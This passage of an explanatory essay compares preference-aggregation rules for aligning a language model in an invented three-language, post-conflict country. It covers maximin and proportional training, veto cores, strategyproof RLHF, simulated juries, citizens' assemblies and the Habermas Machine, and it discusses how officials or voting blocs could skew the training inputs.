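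None of this works unless the state records which answers came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, standard estimation methods can't use comparisons to recover how widely preferences vary. Pooled data also don't show how many people support each answer, which matters for rules that give groups influence in proportion to their size. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that such data give only upper limits on first-choice support. For X, Y and Z these would be 60%, 40% and 25%, so the comparisons alone could not show that Y's true figure is 15%. A random code for each participant would link their answers without recording names, which B speakers in particular might be reluctant to give.

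Some values don't show up in comparisons. Flanigan and Si (2026) argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that a priority such as proportionality applies to a system's behaviour as a whole. For example, a C speaker may want the army's account and B's account to get equal space across all the model's answers about the war, which a choice between two replies to one question can't express. Forced choices also hide the indecision of people who are torn between two of their own values. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

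### Blocs, ministries and outside checks

On a question with only two answers, such as whether to mention court rulings against ministers, the governing party's 55.5% can win every time under either method, unless the drift penalty softens the result. With more answers, the methods differ. Under Nash learning, any bloc of more than half the population that agrees on its first choice still wins every time. Under a fitted reward with *m* equally sampled answers, a bloc can be certain of getting its first choice only if it exceeds (*m* − 1)/*m* of the population, which is two thirds with three answers and 90% with ten. A's 60% falls short of both thresholds, so its victory with the original pool depends on how the other groups rank the answers.

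A could improve its chances by lying. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, observe that people who can influence a model's training may misreport their preferences for their own benefit. In the pool with one paraphrase of Z, Y leads. If one in six A speakers pretended to rank Y last, Y would drop to 0.57, Z would rise to 0.58 and X would win with 0.60. A would have to limit how many of its speakers lied, because Z would win if they all did.

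Wojtowicz and colleagues show that picking one participant at random and following their preferences gives participants no reason to lie, at least if preferences are weighted sums of known features. In the invented country, each answer would then have the same odds as if the model matched the population's distribution of answers.

The ministry has more ways to influence the result than any bloc of voters. It chooses the pool, the pairs, the starting model and β, and it can also decide whose answers to discard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts. There are good reasons to filter this way, but an official could try several cut-offs and keep the one with the most convenient result. The official could also use the repeated questions that reveal strength of feeling as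 a pretext for discarding people with mild preferences, since they often contradict themselves.

An ordinary user sees only the model's replies and could not detect any of this. An opposition party could calculate the Borda scores by hand if the state published the pool, the pairs shown and every choice under its random code, including the discarded ones. This holds whether citizens or other models made the comparisons. To check how often the model should give each answer, the party would also need β and access to the starting model.

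An answer that never entered the pool is much harder to notice. If officials had left out Y, which nobody ranks last, the data would show only a 60–40 split between X and Z. The state could let each language group and opposition party add answers before the comparisons begin. But with a fitted reward, it would also have to discount near-copies, or each group and party would have a reason to submit paraphrases.

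## Aggregation rules that protect smaller groups

A fitted reward and Nash learning both select X from a pool of X, Y and Z, although 40% of the country ranks X last. Other rules give a group something even when it would lose every vote. They might protect whichever group is worst off, give each view a share of the answers, let a minority block what it most dislikes, or divide the wins among groups over many questions.

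To compare them, suppose that everyone gets a satisfaction of 1 from their first choice, 0.5 from their second and 0 from their last.

| What the model gives | A | B | C | National average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Always Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.575 |
| Always Z | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.325 |
| X 60%, Y 15%, Z 25% | 0.675 | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.528 |

### Maximin training

Maximin training makes the worst-off group as satisfied as possible, whatever its size. It chooses Y, which leaves no group below 0.5, whereas X leaves B and C with 0 and Z leaves A with 0. No mixture of answers can raise that minimum, because A's and B's satisfaction always add up to 1. An even mixture of all three answers would also give every group 0.5, but the national average would be lower than with Y. Choosing Y over X lowers the national average by only 0.025, although A loses half its satisfaction.

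*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) brought this idea into the training of language models. The paper proves that a model trained on a single reward must fall short for some groups, and that the guaranteed shortfall is larger for groups with unusual preferences and a small share of the data. In its demonstration, most people wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The model learned to be positive and ignored length.

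One method trains a separate reward model for each group. Engineers then train the language model, repeatedly checking which group's average score is lowest and adjusting the language model to raise that score.

A reward model trained only on C's comparisons has little data to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review test and found that the minority had to be about 20% of the population before it did roughly as well as the majority, and C is only 15%. The paper's alternative trains one shared layer on everyone's comparisons and adds a small part for each group, so C's scores can draw on whatever C has in common with A and B. The table gives the minority's average score on two tasks.

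| Minority's share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared layer | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The scores would have been 0.808 and 0.415 with perfect knowledge of the minority's preferences. The shared layer helps very small groups most, and at C's size the maths results favour separate models. The groups were also simulated and differed over matters such as brevity. The preferences C shares with A, such as a liking for clear prose, are probably a poor guide to how C wants the model to describe a war.

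Both methods work best when engineers know which group each annotator belongs to. When the groups are unknown, Chakraborty and colleagues infer them by fitting several reward models at once, each to the people whose choices it explains best. There is little evidence that this works. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) used software to sort 60 simulated raters by the text of the answers they preferred, but it only partly recovered the true groups. Separate reward models then predicted 67.9% of choices correctly, against 46.9% for a single model, but the single model did worse than chance. In the invented country, such software might group people by whether they prefer long or short answers and miss the language groups entirely.

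Naming the groups in advance is safer, and naming more of them takes little extra data. In the method of Brodkey and colleagues, the number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. Giving C the same guarantee as A takes four times as many comparisons. Once the state has collected enough for C, it can add A's opposition voters, who are as numerous as C, with few additional comparisons.

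Maximin ignores group size, however. Suppose the list also includes a faction, 1% of the country, that gets 1 from Z and 0 from anything else. The best the model can now do for the worst-off group is 0.44, which requires replacing a steady compromise with something close to a lottery that gives X 33% of the time, Y 22% and Z 44%.

A gentler version of maximin sets a floor and maximises average satisfaction while keeping everyone at or above it. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this is equivalent to ordinary weighted averaging, with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. Maximin is the special case in which the floor is as high as possible. In the invented country, with a floor of 0.25 for each group, the model would give X half the time and Y the other half. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied floors to the Community Alignment data, a small number of people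 accounted for everyone else's loss of satisfaction, and the loss grew as the floor rose.

Training a model to maximize the lowest group reward may not be the best way to raise it. *APPA* (2026) reports that, in tests on survey questions, using the lowest group reward as the combined reward gave fairly even results across groups, but the worst-served group did worse than under a method that adjusted the groups' weights during training.

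### A share of the answers for each view

The model could give a randomly picked citizen's favourite answer each time, instead of looking for one that everybody can tolerate. It would then answer X 60% of the time, Y 15% and Z 25%, in proportion to people's first choices.

Comparisons alone give an upper limit on the share of people who rank each answer first: 60% for X, 40% for Y and 25% for Z. Each limit is the answer's lowest vote share against any single rival, because everyone who ranks an answer first chooses it over every rival. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* divides each limit by their total, 1.25, and has the model give X 48% of the time, Y 32% and Z 20%.

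The paper judges such methods by two new axioms:

- Population-proportional alignment requires each answer's probability to be at least α times the share of people who rank it first, for some α above 0. Here α is 0.8, because X gets 48% for its 60% and Z gets 20% for its 25%.
- Population-bounded manipulability limits what a group can gain by misreporting. Under this method, a group with share *w* can never push its favourite above (*w* + 1)/2, so it can make its answer certain only if it is the whole population.

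For A, the second limit is 80%, but the real danger is smaller. If all A speakers pretended to rank Y last, X would rise only from 48% to 52%. Z would also rise, from 20% to 35%, and A speakers would end up less satisfied than if they had answered truthfully.

A fitted reward and Nash learning both fail these axioms, since either can leave a group's favourite with no chance of being chosen. But with *m* answers, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/*m* of its proportional share, which is two thirds with three answers and one fifth with ten. The state could avoid this limit by asking people for their first choice on a few important questions, but it couldn't do that for every question citizens might put to the model.

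The experiments showed a trade-off between proportionality and overall popularity. The researchers used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and measured how often people would prefer each method's recommendation to a random film. RLHF scored 78% but gave some people's favourites no chance of being recommended. The proportional method scored 60%, and every film got at least 49% of its proportional share. On a small language model, the effect was clear for invented questions about favourite colours but weaker for realistic prompts, where another model had to judge which group each answer suited.

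For the conflict, the larger problem is that the rule uses only first choices. Everyone finds Y acceptable, but it would appear only 15% of the time, and C would be less satisfied than under any rule that always chose Y. Proportional chance, like other forms of matching, seems better suited to questions of taste.

### A veto in proportion to size

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed another kind of protection in 1981. A group can block an answer if all its members prefer a large enough share of the pool to it. Smaller groups need a larger share. The answers that no group can block form the proportional veto core.

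For a group with a share *t* of the population, the condition is

share of the pool that every member prefers > 1 − *t*.

B and C together are 40% of the country, so to block an option they must both prefer more than 60% of the pool to it. Both prefer Y and Z, which make up two thirds of the pool, to X, so they can block X. A needs to prefer only more than 40% of the pool, and it prefers two thirds to Z, so it can block Z. A can't block Y, because it prefers only one third of the pool to Y. B and C can't block Y either, so Y is the only option left.

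Unlike a double majority, the veto does not need a list of official groups drawn up beforehand. Any set of people who agree can use it, including A's opposition voters and people in different language groups who have never thought of themselves as allies. Nothing that speakers of A report can prevent X from being blocked, because the block depends only on how B and C rank the answers.

The veto doesn't protect smaller groups when there are only two equally weighted answers, because the rule then becomes majority vote. Suppose the choice is whether to mention court rulings against ministers, and each answer makes up half the pool. The governing party's supporters, who are 55.5% of citizens, can block the mention if they prefer more than 44.5% of the pool to it, and the omission they prefer is 50%. The other citizens can block the omission only if they prefer more than 55.5% of the pool to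 it, and the mention is only 50%.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, extend the veto core to a language model's practically endless supply of possible statements. They propose it for systems such as the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that currently picks its statements by a rule favouring majorities. Their procedure is easy to run:

1. Draw a sample of statements from the pool.
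2. Pick a person at random, who strikes out the statement they like least.
3. Repeat with another random person until one statement is left.

The number of statements and strikes depends on how much slack the state allows, not on the size of the country. Slack is the number of percentage points by which a group must exceed its threshold before its veto counts. B and C exceed theirs by less than seven points, so a slack of seven would let X through. For a slack of five points and 95% certainty, the formula that Chooi and colleagues prove sufficient gives about 48,000 statements, so many that the first few people could hardly find the worst one.

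Much smaller samples worked in simulations. Given 20 of 100 statements and 20 of 100 voters, a veto rule chose statements on abortion that needed an average slack of 0.0008 to avoid being blocked. The figure was 0.0075 for the Borda count and 0.0865 for choosing the statement with the most first-choice votes, which was worse than picking at random. A language model simulated all the voters, so these figures don't show how real people would vote.

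The researchers also had a language model write its own compromise statements, which did well for a mixed American public. When all the voters were conservatives, its statements on abortion needed slack of between 0.11 and 0.28, up from at most 0.01, while the slack for the veto rule stayed near 0.001. A model's compromise may therefore suit the public the model was tuned for much better than it suits C.

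The veto core's main weakness is that it depends on what is in the pool. If the pool holds eight versions of X plus Y and Z, B and C still prefer Y and Z to every version of X, but those two are now only 20% of the pool, below the 60% B and C need to block X. A can now block Y, because A prefers the eight versions of X to Y, and they make up 80% of the pool. Adding a single paraphrase of X would have been enough to stop B and C from blocking it, since Y and Z would then be only half the pool. B and C can block X as long as its versions make up less than 40% of the pool, but above 40%, X wins.

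Counting near-copies as one answer would undo this trick. But Chooi and colleagues give a reason to let the number of copies matter. If a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, the minority can easily block the insult because the insult is such a small part of the pool. A rule that ignored copies would let a slight majority choose the insult. They conclude that voters must find the pool broadly acceptable. One option they suggest is to choose people at random and have a model write a statement from each person's viewpoint.

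In the invented country, that neutral-sounding method would give A its first choice. If each statement expressed its author's favourite, 60% of the pool would be X, and only X would survive. B and C are protected only if their answers get more weight in the pool than their share of the population would give them. That may be justified, but whoever fills the pool is then making the same decision about group weights as before.

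### Sharing out the questions

All these rules can treat each question separately. Suppose 100 contested questions come up and the language groups disagree on every one. If A speakers vote together, majority rule gives them their preferred answer on all 100.

Methods from research on fair public decisions consider all the questions together and aim to leave each group about as satisfied as if it had decided its own share of them. Perpetual voting handles questions as they arrive and gives more weight to people who lost earlier votes. In a simple version, each group gains credit equal to its share of the population before every question. The group with the most credit gets its answer and loses 1 credit.

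| Question | A's credit | B's credit | C's credit | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | A |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | B |
| 3 | 0.80 | −0.25 | 0.45 | A |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.60 | C |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.25 | A |

After 100 questions, group A has won 60, group B 25 and group C 15. Smaller groups can again hope to win later questions. Each question also has one settled answer, so answers are not random.

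Some questions should be excluded from the exchange. B speakers should not have to use credit to learn from the model about their right to an interpreter, and no group should be able to use credit to make the model state a false death toll. Questions about the government's record should also be excluded. If the model's mention of 100 court rulings against ministers were part of the exchange, the governing party's 55.5% share would entitle it to suppress mention of about 55 of them.

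The state would have to decide other questions together. If the model uses A's account to name the war and B's to name the people who fought in it, it may contradict itself. But if these questions are decided as one package, the most divisive issue in the country might come up for decision only once.

Questions also differ in importance. B might win its 25 on greetings, recipes and folk songs while A wins the question about the conflict. Letting groups spread a budget of points over the list would help, but someone still has to write the list. Under the credit rule, the order of the questions also matters. An official who wanted X could put the conflict fifth, when A's credit is far ahead of B's and C's, but drawing the order by lot would prevent that.

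### What dishonest participants can gain

Sharing out questions gives people a new reason to lie, because supporters of an answer that is sure to win anyway can save credit by voting for something else. In the other methods, people may gain by exaggerating.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with just two labellers (annotators). The first cares only about accuracy and the second only about politeness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on politeness. If both labellers are honest, a method that maximises total satisfaction picks A. If the first labeller pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like accuracy, the two views on politeness cancel out and the method picks B. The first labeller's satisfaction then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5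 to 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one existing method, a single dishonest labeller among many can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

Groups can manipulate maximin training too. If A speakers claimed that Y was as bad for them as Z, Y would no longer count as a fair compromise, and the model would give X three times in seven and Y and Z twice each. A's real satisfaction would rise from 0.5 to 0.57, and B's and C's would both fall to 0.43.

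A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with *k* labellers, any strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible total satisfaction, however much data it has. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem. Roughly, a rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options, and either kind of rule does very badly for some populations.

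They therefore accept a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates how much each labeller cares about each feature, takes the median for every feature, and trains the model on a cautious version of the result. A median is hard to manipulate because someone already above it can't raise it by exaggerating. The incentive to lie shrinks as each person answers more questions. However, the guarantee depends on engineers being able to adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently, which they can't do if, for example, a balanced answer has to be longer.

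A more serious objection in a divided country is that the median, which protects against dishonest individuals, can also give the majority everything it wants. If 60% of labellers are A speakers who agree with one another, the median on every feature is A's view. Suppose A rates calling the conflict a rebellion at +1, C at 0 and B at −1. The average is 0.35, but the median is +1.

Following a randomly chosen person is also strategyproof, and it doesn't let A decide every question. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its worst-case loss is unlimited, because it can override a few people's strong preferences to satisfy many people's mild ones. On real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the loss was limited. They also show that voting separately on each question removes the incentive to lie, at least if preferences are weighted sums of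 known features. However, A wins all 100 questions when each is decided by a separate majority vote.

### What the rules take as given

If the pool contains X, Y and Z and the sample is accurate, A can't get X every time under any of three rules: maximin training, choosing a random citizen's favourite, or the veto core. The next table shows what happens when someone changes the pool or the participants but still applies the rule correctly. Satisfaction with each answer stays the same, whatever else is in the pool.

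| Change | Maximin | Random citizen's favourite | Veto core |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Y | X 60%, Y 15%, Z 25% | Y |
| Add a clumsy paraphrase of X | Y | X 60%, Y 15%, Z 25% | X |
| Leave out Y | X 33%, Z 67% | X 60%, Z 40% | X |
| Merge B and C into one group | X 16%, Y 84% | X 60%, Y 15%, Z 25% | Y |
| Include nobody from C | X and Z equally often, with any amount of Y | X 71%, Z 29% | X |

The veto core gives the best result for B and C when the inputs are fair, but the worst when they are not. It can fail even when no group is left out entirely. In the earlier case where a tenth of residents lacked papers, A's share rose to two thirds, so B and C could no longer block X.

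Most changes to the pool don't affect maximin's result, but shifting one group's scores relative to another's can. Comparisons determine only the gaps between a group's scores, so a reward model predicts the same choices if engineers add 1 to every score. If they do this for B and C but not for A, A looks like the worst-off group, and training gives X every time. Scaling each group's scores from 0 for its worst answer to 1 for its best would prevent this, provided that the state fixed the scale before seeing the results.

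The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* includes an optional setting that shifts probability towards answers with broad support. Answer X appears 48% of the time when the setting is 0 and 91% of the time when it is 10. A ministry could easily defend using the setting because some shift is reasonable.

An opposition party could detect a change that large by asking the model the same question 400 times in each language, which would measure X's frequency to within about five points. Maximin is harder to check, because the party can't tell from the answers which group the engineers treated as worst off. It would need each group's scores, or its own survey of how satisfied people were. For the veto core, Chooi and colleagues have published software that calculates how close any answer comes to surviving every block. To make this check possible, the state would have to publish the pool and every participant's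 full ranking under a random code, because a block depends on which individuals agree with one another, and group totals don't show that.

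## Deciding by jury or citizens' assembly

Vetoes and weighted votes use opinions that people already hold. Members of a citizens' assembly hear evidence and argue before they vote, and some change their minds. In a simulated jury, software predicts the votes and nobody meets. A third kind of system gives each person an AI delegate, a software agent that joins the discussion for them. All three produce a verdict from a limited number of people, but only the assembly's members consider the question and vote on it themselves.

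### Simulated juries

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, introduced the simulated jury as a way to decide whether online comments are toxic. They used 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people out of a pool of 17,280. The raters had also reported their gender, race, politics and other characteristics. Reduced to a choice between toxic and not toxic, their ratings conflicted 35.9% of the time. The method has four steps:

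1. Train a model to predict how each rater would score any comment, using the text, the rater's groups and the rater's own past scores.
2. Describe who should fill the seats, such as six conservatives and six liberals.
3. Draw matching raters at random, predict their scores and average them.
4. Repeat this with many juries, then report the median jury's result and how many juries would have decided differently.

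The predictions were off from people's real scores by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody. A version given only each rater's group memberships was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from treating raters as individuals. This matters in the invented country because a model given only someone's language would miss A's opposition voters.

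Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to each fill a 12-seat jury. The share of non-white people in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times the share among the people who labelled the data. Using these juries in place of a standard classifier changed 14% of the classifications.

The moderators decided who sat on the jury, and Gordon and colleagues recommend the method for "a well-intentioned actor". The method also needs past ratings from every kind of person on the jury. With few ratings from C speakers, the model would tend to pull their predicted views towards those of A speakers, as partial pooling does.

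Simulated jurors don't talk to one another, and adding a simulated discussion may make the result less reliable. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports the finding in its title. A reasoning task is very different from a dispute about a war, but a false consensus would do more harm in the dispute.

### Size, quotas and thresholds

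If the invented country draws 12 jurors at random, the chance that none of them speaks C is 0.85¹² = 0.14. The chance that A speakers hold at least seven seats is

Σ C(12, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(12 − *k*), summed from *k* = 7 to 12,

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors from 12. This comes to 0.67. The table compares that jury with one of 100.

| Chance that | 12 jurors | 100 jurors |
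|---|---|---|
| no juror speaks C | 14% | almost zero |
| A speakers hold more than half the seats | 67% | 97% |
| A speakers hold at least two thirds | 44% | 9% |
| the governing party's supporters hold more than half | 54% | 84% |

A larger jury will almost certainly include C speakers and have an A majority that outvotes them. If jurors vote as their groups do and a simple majority decides, a jury of 100 chooses X about 97% of the time. Jury learning has the same problem at any size, because it reports the median of many juries. If seats are filled at random and the predictions are accurate, two thirds of small juries would have an A majority, so the median would always match A's view.

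Requiring two thirds of the votes reverses the effect of size, since A reaches that threshold in 44% of small juries but only 9% of large ones. Quotas can remove the remaining chance. If 100 seats are divided among the groups in proportion to population, A gets exactly 60 and can never pass X alone, but B and C can't pass Y either. Unless some A speakers accept Y, the jury reaches no verdict and the model gives whatever answer the rules prescribe for a deadlock, so whoever writes that rule may decide the question.

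If each group has four of the 12 seats, B and C together hold exactly two thirds and could impose Y on A. A state that wanted agreement from all sides would therefore have to require at least nine votes. A has good reason to prefer proportional seats and a simple majority, while B and C have good reason to prefer equal seats and a higher threshold. The state therefore has to settle the seat allocation and the voting threshold before anyone knows which question will come first.

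### Choosing people by lot

Selection by lot, or sortition, normally takes two draws. Organisers invite a large random sample of the public, then choose a panel from those who accept, using quotas to make it resemble the population. Quotas are necessary because some people are more likely to accept. Pow and Garry (2023), in *What Happens When Mini-Publics Are Held in a Deeply Divided Place?*, mention older people, the better educated and those more interested in politics.

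Quotas can leave some volunteers with very little chance of selection. For example, a panel of two might need one speaker of A and one speaker of C, and also one man and one woman. Nine men and one woman who speak A volunteer, along with one man and one woman who speak C. If the organisers toss a coin to choose the C speaker and then draw an A speaker of the other sex at random, the woman who speaks A has a 50% chance of a seat and each man who speaks A has less than 6%.

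A fair selection algorithm assigns odds to every panel that meets the quotas, so that the volunteer least likely to be chosen has as good a chance as possible. In this example, it would choose the woman from C 90% of the time, and the man from C and every A speaker would each have a 10% chance. For a real assembly, the organisers could publish 1,000 numbered panels that reflect the odds, with codes in place of names, and draw one number in public. Officials could then influence the quotas and the list of volunteers, but not the final draw.

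The algorithm balances only the characteristics that organisers list. In 2018, a 75-person assembly in Northern Ireland discussed social care for older people. Its shares of Catholics and Protestants were within about four percentage points of the population's. But according to Pow and Garry, Irish nationalists made up 47.8% of the assembly and only 20.5% of the population. An assembly in the invented country could match the census on language and still have far too few of A's opposition voters. A quota for party support would prevent that, but volunteers would have to tell the organisers how they vote.

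### Deliberation in divided societies

*Deliberating across Deep Divides* (Luskin, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2014) lists several good reasons to doubt that enemies in a recent conflict can deliberate at all. The two sides may distrust each other, refuse to listen, or see each other's arguments as a cover for self-interest.

Experiments in Belgium give some grounds for optimism about deliberation across a language divide. Caluwaerts and Deschouwer (2013), in *Building bridges across political divides*, varied whether discussion groups included both Dutch and French speakers and which rule they used to reach a decision. The mixed groups deliberated better under every rule. The rule was also a strong predictor of how well a group deliberated, so the threshold for a decision may affect the discussion as well as the vote, perhaps because people who can win without the other side have less need to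 listen to it. However, Caluwaerts and Reuchamps (2014), in *Does Inter-group Deliberation Foster Inter-group Appreciation?*, found in two Belgian experiments that the quality of discussion had only a limited effect on changes in people's attitudes towards the other side.

Northern Ireland has tried deliberation after a violent conflict. In January 2007, researchers held a deliberative poll in Omagh, a mixed Catholic and Protestant area, on how to reorganise its schools. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample, brings some of them together to learn about and discuss the subject, and then surveys them again. According to Participedia's *A Deliberative Poll on Education Policy in Northern Ireland* (2011), interviewers questioned 565 parents at randomly selected addresses, and 127 attended the event. They read balanced briefing materials, talked in groups of ten with a trained facilitator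 and put questions to a panel of experts. Of these parents, 121 answered the survey again at the end of the day.

The organisers' slides, Newcastle University, Stanford University and Queen's University Belfast's *A Deliberative Poll on Education* (2018), report these changes:

| Participants who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| were Catholic and thought Protestants open to reason | 33% of Catholics | 56% |
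| were Protestant and thought Catholics open to reason | 37% of Protestants | 46% |
| wanted to keep all existing types of school | 60% | 43% |
| wanted schools to work with their nearest neighbours | 60% | 72% |

These results are encouraging but fragile. Only about 40 of the 121 participants were Protestants, so the rise from 37% to 46% represents roughly four people. Three quarters of the participants were women, and everyone had agreed to spend a Saturday discussing schools with the other community. The poll also concerned the practical problem of falling enrolment rather than who was to blame for the violence.

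Pow and Garry studied two later events, the assembly on social care and a one-day forum on a more divisive subject. At the forum, held in March 2019, 49 people discussed whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom or join a united Ireland. More than 90% of participants at each event said the discussion was respectful, and those at the forum agreed more strongly. In the social care assembly, 63% of participants said their views had changed, whereas 55% of those at the forum said theirs had not. Different organisers ran the two events in different ways, so the subject may not explain the whole difference. Neither event had the power to decide anything, and Pow and Garry suggest that higher stakes could have made the discussion worse.

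An assembly on X, Y and Z could therefore be polite and well informed and still end with most A speakers ranking X first, so its verdict would depend on how seats were allocated and what share of the vote was required. But if a quarter of A's 60 members came to accept Y as the official answer, Y would have 55 of the 100 votes. It would reach two thirds if 27 of the 60 accepted it.

People who weren't there might reject even a unanimous verdict. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* discusses the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection that if members change their minds during the process, many of the people they represent will no longer agree with them. One reply is that the verdict shows what the whole public would think under good conditions. B speakers might accept this if they trusted the conditions, so the state would probably have to broadcast the sessions and publish the evidence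 in all three languages.

### Interpretation between languages

Mixed discussion in the invented country needs interpreters for three languages, which means six directions of interpretation, and few people may be able to work directly between B and C. If interpreters go through A's language instead, everything that B and C speakers say to one another passes through the vocabulary of the group that fought B. An interpreter who has a second to choose between "rebellion" and "struggle" could change the meaning of a speech. The organisers can agree on a glossary with all three groups beforehand, and record the speaker and the interpreter so that people can check the interpretation.

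Holding everything in A's language would be cheaper, since many B and C speakers probably know it. But it would exclude those who don't and leave the rest arguing in a second language against native speakers. In the experiment in Kenya, bilingual people reported less ethnic grievance in English than in Swahili, so using A's language might also change what B and C speakers say.

Each group could instead talk in its own language and exchange written conclusions. This might make each group more extreme. *Deliberation and Polarization*, however, describes a laboratory experiment in which 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation, and discussion made their decisions more moderate whether or not the group was like-minded. But sharing money with refugees is a very different task from describing a war, and Pow and Garry cite a study in which deliberation increased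 polarisation and prejudice. Given the Belgian results, mixed tables seem better for most of the work, with short single-language sessions where people can check that they have understood.

Translated briefing papers may still be too difficult to read. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a European project that develops AI tools for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. By the project's assessment, between 92% and 96% of sentences in documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations needed simplifying. A language model can do much of the simplifying, but it might well remove the qualifications that made an account of the conflict acceptable to both sides.

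### The Habermas Machine

A language model can also act as the mediator. The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes a statement that a group might jointly endorse. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five who never spoke to one another.

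Each participant privately writes a short opinion. One model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that elects any statement that beats every other one head to head. The participants then rank the leading statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner. They criticize the winner in writing, the first model drafts new versions, and everyone votes again.

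Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a financial incentive, not professionals. Agreement within groups, measured as the gap between the shares on each side of a question, rose by about eight percentage points. Agreement didn't change when people only read one another's opinions, so the mediation seems to have caused the increase.

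The researchers tested whether the statements favoured majorities by using software to place every opinion and statement on a scale from disagreeing to agreeing. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so criticism gave them somewhat more influence than their share of the group.

People's own views, however, shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority side in 20% to 26%. Sharoff sees this shift as qualifying the study's positive results. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people moved further towards the majority when more of the statements they read leaned that way, which counts against the simplest explanation, that majority-leaning statements caused the shift.

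They also ran an online assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. It met for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit, the United Kingdom's departure from the European Union, did not change, and views on a civil war seem more likely to stay the same too than to shift.

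The voting rule in the Habermas Machine does not guarantee minorities their extra weight. If the choice were only between X, Y and Z and nobody changed their ranking, the Schulze method would pick X, because X beats both Y and Z. B and C would need the model to draft a statement that enough A speakers preferred to X. Replacing the rule with a proportional veto would protect them more firmly.

### Reassessments and the case against consensus

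*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the machine's creators, points out that a fair voting rule is not enough if the inputs are unfair. The model that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or other languages. In the original experiments, nothing ensured that the drafting model's statements covered a range of views. In the invented country, both weaknesses would probably hurt C most. Participants' votes offer some protection, but participants can choose only among the statements the machine shows them.

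The later paper also considers much larger groups. A model could read thousands of opinions at once, but its statement might be bland, and people couldn't easily check whether it reflected their opinions. The paper proposes seating 1,000 people at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the tables in clusters of ten and then combining the clusters. Participants could inspect the statement at every level.

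In a divided country, this could enlarge a majority. If the organisers assigned seats at random, about 63 of the 100 tables would have a majority of A speakers, 20 would be evenly split and 17 would have a majority of B and C speakers. If each table's statement followed its majority, B and C speakers would have much less influence in the second round than their 40% share of the seats. Giving every table the same mix of languages would not help, because A speakers would then have six of the ten seats at every table. The later rounds would need to consider individual votes as well as the tables' statements.

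*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports the main arguments of critics who think consensus is the wrong aim. Volpe notes that Habermas did not say deliberation should be designed to produce consensus, and argues that a system built to maximise agreement can undermine people's freedom to speak for themselves. Others object that such a system replaces political action with an optimised text. A group might endorse a statement because it avoids the value conflict they came to discuss.

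Tessler and colleagues had replied to a version of this objection in their 2024 paper, arguing that a group statement need not express a single view and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement that remains. Y is such a statement. The objection is stronger against a statement such as "the conflict was a tragedy for everyone", which all three groups might approve but from which a pupil would learn nothing about the dispute.

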